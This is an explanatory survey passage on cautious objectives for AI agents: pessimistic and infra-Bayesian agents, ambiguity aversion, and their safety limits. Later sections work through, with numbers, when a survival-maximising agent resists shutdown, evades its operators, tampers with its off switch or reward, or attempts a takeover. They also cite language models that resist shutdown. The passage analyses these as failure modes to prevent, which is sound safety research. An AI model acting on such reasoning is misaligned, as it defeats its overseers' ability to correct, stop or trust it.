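In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent to avoid disasters that nobody has specified. They point out that robust decision processes assume roughly accurate transition probabilities everywhere. To learn those probabilities, an agent would have to visit the failure states it should avoid.

Cohen and Hutter's agent starts with a countable collection of world-models, each with a positive prior probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it ranks the models from most to least probable and takes them in order until their total probability exceeds a fixed number β. For example, if four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%, the agent considers the first two when β = 0.8 and the first three when β = 0.95. It then finds the policy with the highest expected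 discounted reward in the worst of these models. They call that reward the pessimistic value.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, choose an action for it. To decide when, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their current probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

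Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring tends to zero. Their main safety result concerns any event E that has not yet happened. For each such event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w,

where w is the prior probability of a particular world-model. That model is a twin of the real world, identical until E happens, after which every reward is zero for ever. Until E happens, the evidence cannot distinguish the twin from the real world, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models the agent considers. Causing E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The mentor may still cause E.

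The result does not require anyone to describe E or recognise it as bad, but it does require several assumptions:

- The agent's collection includes the true world-model, and its collection of mentor-models includes the mentor's actual policy.
- The collection contains every world-model within some limit on computing time and memory, and a program can check whether E has happened within a related limit. This guarantees that the twin is included.
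- Actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

If the twin has a prior probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires an extreme β of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent begins with much more confidence in the true model. The theorem also treats a medical breakthrough the same way as an explosion, since both may be unprecedented. The performance results set no time limit, so a very pessimistic agent might rely on its mentor for a long time. The agent is a mathematical ideal that nobody could run except with very simple collections of models.

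### How infra-Bayesianism mixes averages and worst cases

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee fails if the true world-model is missing from the agent's collection, which is likely when the world is more complicated than the agent. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents infra-Bayesianism as an answer to this problem. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis, then averages these worst cases, weighting each by its hypothesis's prior probability.

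Suppose an agent assigns a 50% probability to its hazard rate being exactly 1% and a 50% probability to its being somewhere between 1% and 4%. Its expected lifespan is 100 periods under the first hypothesis and, in the worst case, 25 under the second, so the agent averages the two and values its situation at 62.5. A maxmin agent that put every rate into one set would value it at 25. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the approach to decision processes whose transition probabilities are sets, much like the robust processes above.

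Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms, one that paid 1 unit with 30% probability and one that paid 1 unit with 70% probability, without knowing which was which. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 units. The infra-Bayesian agent averaged over which arm paid more but took the worst case over whether the world was risky.

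| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the world. The infra-Bayesian agent did only as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and better than one with a badly mistaken prior. In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm loses 0.4 units, so a median regret of 39.6 is equivalent to choosing it 99 times. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this loss. Their agent also handles only small problems in which actions do not change its state, so it has not been tested with a budget or the possibility of ruin.

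### Who chooses the set?

The most serious practical difficulty is that the result depends on which distributions the designer includes. The maxmin agent rejects the new component if its hazard rate could be anything from 0.005 to 0.015, but would accept it if the upper limit were 0.0099. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not help the designer choose the set of distributions, because it derives the set from preferences the agent already has. Karni and colleagues describe the set as all the probabilities compatible with the agent's information, but for untested hardware these might include a failure probability of 1.

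Cohen and Hutter respond by using the evidence to select the set, with β as the only parameter. A smooth agent can include extreme distributions and give them little weight. Both methods reduce the influence of any single arbitrary limit, but both require a prior over models, which ambiguity-averse rules were meant to avoid.

### Can caution prevent an agent from acting?

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, proposes that an agent keep the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* sets out the strict standard for preference used in this approach, which requires one option to be at least as good as another under every distribution in the set. Neither the new component nor the tested one meets this standard against the other, so the agent keeps whichever is already installed. Fewer changes meet the standard as the set widens, and an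 agent with running costs could go broke by keeping what it has.

The paper pairs this standard with the maxmin rule, which uses the same set of distributions but can compare any two options. However, if the set is wide enough to include a distribution under which the agent fails immediately whatever it does, every option has the same worst case and the agent is indifferent between them. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this if the designer makes unavoidable failure a separate hypothesis. That hypothesis then adds the same amount to every option's score, so it does not affect the choice.

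Excessive pessimism can also prevent learning. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one arm gave a reward with a probability between 30% and 70% and the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and an unknown process could change both probabilities at every step. The agent always chose the second arm and would have continued even if the first had given rewards more often for years. This is sensible if an opponent may be setting a trap, but the agent misses rewards if the first arm is better. Cohen and Hutter mention experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

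### Changing plans after new information

Ambiguity aversion can also make an agent abandon its plans. Suppose an agent will win €1 if the ball from Ellsberg's urn is green. If it is not green, the agent learns this and can then bet on red or yellow. Beforehand, planning to bet on yellow guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on yellow.

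It then learns that the ball is not green. If it updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' rule, the probability of red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of yellow is between 0 and 2/3. The agent bets on red, even though it had already accounted for this news when it made its plan.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents the reversal by keeping a record of what the agent would have won in the cases it has ruled out. For each distribution, the agent adds the probability of green, which would have won, to the probability of the colour it is considering. Yellow still scores 2/3 and red 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. But its choice now depends on a prize it can no longer win. If green had paid nothing, the agent would bet on red, even with the same information about the ball and the same two bets.

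Rectangular sets also give consistent plans, because the designer lets the adversary choose the probability of green and the split between red and yellow separately. The probability of red can then be as low as 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The agent plans to bet on red and does so, but it gives up a guaranteed 2/3 chance of winning.

### Whose worst case?

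A maxmin agent protects only what its objective measures, so the maxmin rule, like CVaR, does not stop the AI assistant with a budget of 10 from giving its most dangerous answer. Even if the assistant knows only that the chance of a large loss is between 1% and 8%, that answer scores 8.4 in the worst case, compared with 8 for the moderate answer.

An agent that values its own lifespan might treat its operators as a danger. Suppose it does not know whether their chance of shutting it down each year is 1% or 20%, and that evading them would expose it to a known yearly hazard of 10%. An agent that considered both shutdown rates equally likely would expect to last about 52 years if it cooperated and 10 if it evaded them, so it would cooperate. A maxmin agent would evade them, because its worst case under cooperation is an expected 5 years. It would cooperate only if it thought the hazard of evasion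 might exceed 20%.

Cohen and Hutter's design offers some protection here, because its guarantee covers unprecedented events whether or not they reduce the agent's reward. If no agent action has ever disabled the operators' controls, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take an action that does. Cohen and Hutter also consider an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people enter its reward. The agent may be unsure whether its reward is the number typed or the operators' satisfaction. If it considers both possibilities, seizing the keyboard has a low worst-case value, because it would not satisfy the operators. They present this argument informally and do not claim to have settled the question.

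## Which safety needs do these objectives leave unmet?

An agent can handle gambles sensibly and still resist shutdown, seize control from its operators, pursue the wrong goal or take risks that its user would reject. No objective described so far prevents all of these problems. Caution changes how an agent weighs gambles, but these problems depend mostly on what the agent counts as a loss and whose losses it counts.

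### Shutdown as a loss

An agent with a survival or lifespan objective never prefers a shorter life to a longer one when both are certain. Suppose its operators are about to switch it off and it could resist. If failure leads only to the shutdown it faced anyway, resisting can lengthen its life but can't shorten it. An agent that maximises expected lifespan therefore resists, whether or not it discounts. Agents that use CVaR or the maxmin rule may be indifferent, because the worst cases can be the same either way, but they never prefer to comply. An agent that maximises mean minus variance could prefer to comply, but only because that rule can penalise a small chance of a very long life.

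Caution makes more difference when a compliant agent has something to lose. Suppose the operators will retire an agent after 60 periods. An escape attempt has a 70% chance of letting it last 100 periods and a 30% chance of immediate shutdown. A risk-neutral agent tries to escape because the attempt gives it 70 periods on average. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the 60 certain periods at 45.3 and the escape attempt at 44.4, so it complies. If the operators will retire it after 40 periods instead, compliance is worth only 33.1, and this agent also tries to escape.

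Some objectives don't always give an agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent that maximises its chance of operating at step T has no reason to resist being shut down after T. An agent that maximises total or average reward resists only if it expects continuing to increase that reward.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only task is to survive in an environment that can read and rewrite its code. The agent scores 1 for each step in which its code matches the original and 0 otherwise, and it maximises its expected total over a fixed number of future steps. This is a lifespan objective in which any change to the code counts as death. The agent would object to a security patch as much as to deletion, but it would accept a brief pause if the original code then ran for longer.

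Ring and Orseau argue that this agent stops exploring in some environments. In their example, one of the agent's two actions may delete its program for a step. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never tries that action again, so it can't find out whether the action has become harmless. It may miss information that would have helped it survive.

Agents may also resist shutdown for other reasons. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues on language models that resist shutdown when a task is incomplete.

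### How the sign of the reward matters

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) analyses death for AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies and so receives no observation. They prove that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero.

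The agent's attitude to death depends on whether the rewards it gets while alive are above or below zero. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative and it has something to gain by living. If all rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can.

Adding or subtracting a constant can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can work quickly for ten steps at a reward of 0.6 per step, work slowly at 0.3 per step, or shut down at once.

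| Plan | Total reward | Total after subtracting 0.5 from each step's reward | Total after subtracting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work quickly | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Work slowly | 3 | −2 | −7 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent always prefers quick work to slow work, because both last ten steps and the designer subtracts the same amount from each. Shutdown moves from last place to first, because the designer subtracts nothing after the agent stops. Subtracting exactly 0.6 would make the agent indifferent between quick work and shutdown, but if it later found work worth 0.7 a step, it would resist shutdown again.

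Even with positive rewards, the agent would risk death for a 51% chance of doubling its remaining life, as the lifespan maximiser would.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard. A sufficiently capable agent would then destroy itself instead of improving itself towards superintelligence, and nobody would have to specify in advance which behaviour was too dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk. Such an agent might, for example, cause a disaster so that its operators would switch it off. They also acknowledge that giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

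Surviving also lowers an agent's estimate of the risk it faces. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that its environment is safe or carries a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it puts the probability of the dangerous environment at only 11%, and its estimate of the risk per step falls from 5% to 1.1%. This update is correct, since 88% of agents in the dangerous environment would have died by then. But the survivors there still face a 10% risk at each step, and they now underestimate it even more.

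Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death tends to zero along the path it follows, even in a risky environment. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it has never tried them and survived. By the same reasoning, an agent that has repeatedly disobeyed its operators without consequences may become too confident that disobedience is safe.

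### Preferences between lives of the same length

Elliott Thornley has proposed a direct remedy for shutdown resistance. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the agent, which would prefer one possible history to another only if both were equally long. It might prefer a day in which it collects ten coins to a day in which it collects nine, but it would have no preference between either day and an hour in which it collects three.

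Thornley's proposal requires an agent to have preferences only between lives of the same length. A survival objective treats all lives of the same length as equally good, so it gives an agent preferences only between lives of different lengths. An agent that satisfied both conditions would have no preferences at all, so a designer has to replace the survival objective to use Thornley's proposal.

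Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the agent were indifferent between the nine-coin day and the three-coin hour, transitivity would require it to prefer the ten-coin day to the hour, which the proposal rules out. The agent's preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

The condition concerns histories, so the designer also needs a rule for gambles. Suppose there is a 50% chance that operators will switch an agent off at noon, when it will have 4 coins. Otherwise it will run until evening and finish with 10. For one coin, it can tamper with the switch and reduce the chance of a noon shutdown to 1%. Tampering raises the expected number of coins from 7 to 8.94, so an agent that maximises expected coins will tamper. But tampering leaves the agent with 3 coins instead of 4 if it stops at noon, and 9 instead of 10 if it stops in the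 evening. An agent will therefore leave the switch alone if it never chooses a plan that is worse than an alternative at every possible length.

According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents on this idea in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. The agents collect coins and can press buttons that make the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measure two things:

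- Neutrality is highest when an agent is equally likely to bring about each possible length.
- Usefulness depends on how many coins an agent collects compared with the most it could expect to collect in a game of the same length.

Their training method reduces the reward for repeating a game length, which encourages the agent to vary the length. In a simplified version, an agent plays two games and can't remember the first while playing the second. It earns 1 for collecting all the available coins in a game, but only 0.9 in the second game if that game is as long as the first. An agent that always chooses the long game earns 1.9, while one that picks the length at random with equal odds averages 1.95.

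Neutrality about the length of its life removes one of an agent's motives for resisting shutdown, but others can remain. The agent would still block the switch if doing so gave it more coins at every length. It also has no reason of its own to avoid an accident that destroys it, so its owner may have to protect it in some other way. If it chooses lengths at random, it may stop before finishing a job.

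Incomplete preferences don't necessarily expose the agent to bad trades, as the earlier painting example showed. It is less clear whether training in small games would carry over to a capable agent that could disable a real off switch, especially if the agent understood what its trainers wanted to see.

### When taking control is the safest option

Ring and Orseau note that an agent might reach a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The least risky of these options depends on the agent's situation.

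Suppose an agent has a yearly hazard rate of d if it defers to its operators and c if it takes control. An attempt to take control succeeds with probability s, and failure means immediate shutdown. Its expected lifespan is 1/d years if it defers and s/c years if it makes the attempt, so it tries to take control if

s > c/d.

If an agent faces a 10% hazard rate from its operators and other dangers, and taking control would reduce this to 1%, an attempt is worthwhile as long as its chance of success is above 10%. But if people also maintain the agent's hardware, and its hazard rate without them would be 20%, no attempt is worthwhile. Deferring to people can therefore be safer for an agent that depends on them.

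Making the agent's hardware more reliable can strengthen its incentive to remove its operators. Suppose the total hazard rate is 10%, of which the operators account for one percentage point. Removing them would reduce the rate to 9%, so the agent needs more than a 90% chance of success to justify the attempt. If engineers eliminate other dangers and bring the total down to 2%, removing the operators would halve it, and a chance of just over 50% is enough. Operators who use the off switch more often also give the agent a stronger reason to disable it.

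The horizon also matters. The table shows the chance of surviving to a fixed date if the hazard rate is 10% under deference and 1% under control.

| Horizon | Survival if the agent defers | Survival after a successful takeover | Chance of success needed to justify an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 95% | 62% |
| 20 years | 12% | 82% | 15% |
| 50 years | 0.5% | 61% | 0.9% |

An agent that has to survive for a long time may therefore prefer a takeover attempt that will almost certainly fail, because deference gives it an even lower chance of surviving that long. A short horizon or heavy discounting makes the agent more willing to defer to its operators. Under the same two hazard rates, an agent maximising discounted lifespan prefers takeover only if the chance of success is above 18% with a discount factor of 0.99, or above 57% with a factor of 0.9.

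Greater aversion to bad outcomes deters an agent from trying to take control only while the attempt is dangerous for it. An agent that maximises the 5% CVaR of its lifespan defers if the attempt has at least a 5% chance of failing. But if success is 99% likely, taking control raises its CVaR from one year to about two, so it makes the attempt. Similarly, the maxmin agent described earlier evaded its operators because it thought they might be more dangerous than life without them. Payments for cooperation can give a CARA agent a reason to defer, but these also stop working when a takeover is almost sure to succeed.

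Alexander Turner and colleagues argued more broadly in 2021 that agents with many different goals tend to avoid shutdown. They reasoned that an agent that stays in operation can still reach more outcomes, and the one it values most is likely to be among them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that results about most rearrangements of an agent's values are weak evidence of how that agent will behave, and argues that feasible technical solutions could remove the threat. The first objection gives no reassurance about an agent with a survival objective, because its designer has already chosen a goal that conflicts with shutdown.

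### Caution about the wrong thing

A risk-averse agent avoids outcomes that are bad according to its objective. If the objective is wrong, caution can make the agent's behaviour worse. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a program that played the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* and never finished the course because it could score more by circling through targets along the way.

Suppose finishing such a race gives an 80% chance of 100 points and a 20% chance of 20, while circling gives a certain 70. A risk-neutral agent races, because racing earns 84 points on average. An agent that maximises its 20% CVaR chooses to circle, because the worst fifth of races earn only 20 points. The designer wanted the agent to race carefully, but its caution leads it not to race at all.

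Caution about one quantity can make an agent reckless about another. Rethink Priorities imagines a passenger who is very averse to being late. Their self-driving car calculates that driving 30 miles an hour over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, but doing so puts people's lives at risk.

An agent might tamper with its own reward. Ring and Orseau model this with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent alter its observations before it receives them. A reward-maximising agent uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. An agent that would otherwise earn 0.5 on average uses the box by the time it is two-thirds sure it has one. A constant maximum reward also has no variance, so a risk-averse agent that was sure of the box would have no reason to refuse it.

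Once the agent controls its reward, it can lose reward only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the code can only be replaced by a trivial program that earns nothing. They argue informally that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like the survival agent. Such an agent could therefore pursue little besides its own survival, even if its designer never asked for that.

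Ring and Orseau favour an agent that seeks knowledge, because false observations would teach it nothing about the world. But this agent needs its code intact to keep learning, so it still has a reason to resist shutdown. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids some harms nobody has specified, but often by deferring to a mentor whose judgement makes up for what its objective leaves out.

### Whose attitude to risk should the agent have?

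An agent that acts for people should take risks they can accept. A survival objective doesn't ensure this, because it makes the agent's willingness to risk resources depend on the agent's circumstances. An agent that seemed cautious enough in tests might start gambling with its user's money when its own budget ran low.

Even without a survival objective, it may be unclear whose risk attitude an agent should adopt. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022). The agent could act for an individual user, who faces one decision at a time, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of decisions at once by choosing the agent's program.

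In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. But over 100 independent emergencies, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the probability of saving fewer than the 100 people saved by the certain option is only about 0.04%. A designer who decides for all 100 cases therefore has a strong reason to choose the gamble.

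The gamble's advantage takes longer to appear if the options are closer in value. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 emergencies, this gamble saves fewer people than the certain option about 46% of the time. That probability falls to 1% only after about 27,000 emergencies. Repetition also helps much less if one software error can ruin every rescue.

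In another example, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Thoma expects many people to prefer staying in lane because it rules out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying causes 300 deaths on average and changing lanes causes 200. The chance that changing lanes causes more than 250 deaths is about 0.7%.

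Some risk-averse rules conflict with these people's judgement. An agent that minimises the average number of deaths in the worst 5% of cases changes lanes, because that average is 0.04 if it changes and 0.06 if it stays. An expected-utility maximiser stays only if it regards two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. A designer who is asked only for a "cautious" car therefore can't know what it should do.

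Thoma gives reasons for both the users' and the designers' perspectives. Reasonable people disagree about risk, which supports letting users choose their own settings. It may also be unfair to hold users responsible for decisions that make sense only across thousands of cases. But designers do settle thousands of cases at once, and following each user's caution would almost certainly cause more deaths overall. Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't resolve the conflict, because the car still needs one program. The conflict isn't a coordination problem either, because a user's odds don't improve when other people's cars take the same gamble.

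Rethink Priorities' reports, which OpenAI funded, distinguish two kinds of agent. A proxy agent, such as one that writes emails in a user's name, should copy that user's attitude to risk. For an off-the-shelf tool, developers set or limit the risk attitude, and users choose from a menu, as they might choose a pension fund. The reports reproduce one such menu, in which $10,000 grew between 1970 and 2014 to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in an aggressive portfolio, with a maximum loss of 44%.

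Copying a user's risk attitude requires a reliable way to measure it. Economists often ask people to choose between hypothetical lotteries, but Rethink Priorities advises against training agents on these answers. In experiments by Holt and Laury (2002), 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, and participants became more cautious when the money was real. Different methods also don't rank people consistently from most to least cautious.

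A simpler question may work better. Dohmen and colleagues asked roughly 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted what people did in experiments with real payoffs. A single trait explained about 60% of the variation in people's attitudes to risk in areas such as health, driving and money. But the evidence is mixed. A later review by Holt and Laury found little sign that lottery choices explain the risks people say they take in everyday life.

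Rethink Priorities therefore suggests asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five broad classes. A travel agent program might have the most cautious users arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight and the least cautious one hour before. It could then adjust to each user's feedback about travel without applying what it learns to their health or savings. The reports also recommend that developers publish their agents' track records, explain who is responsible for what, and refuse to copy reckless attitudes.

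Developers still need a default for users whose risk attitudes they don't know. Buchak argues for assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver can fix broken seat belts without the passengers' permission, even if this makes them late, but needs their permission to drive without fixing the belts. Rethink Priorities replies that missing a large gain can also harm someone, and that giving losses more weight than missed gains already assumes risk aversion.

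These methods measure the attitudes of users, who may not be the people at risk. Pedestrians don't choose the settings of a self-driving car near them, and accident victims don't choose the rescue centre's program. Even an agent that matches its user's risk attitude perfectly may expose other people to risks they would refuse.
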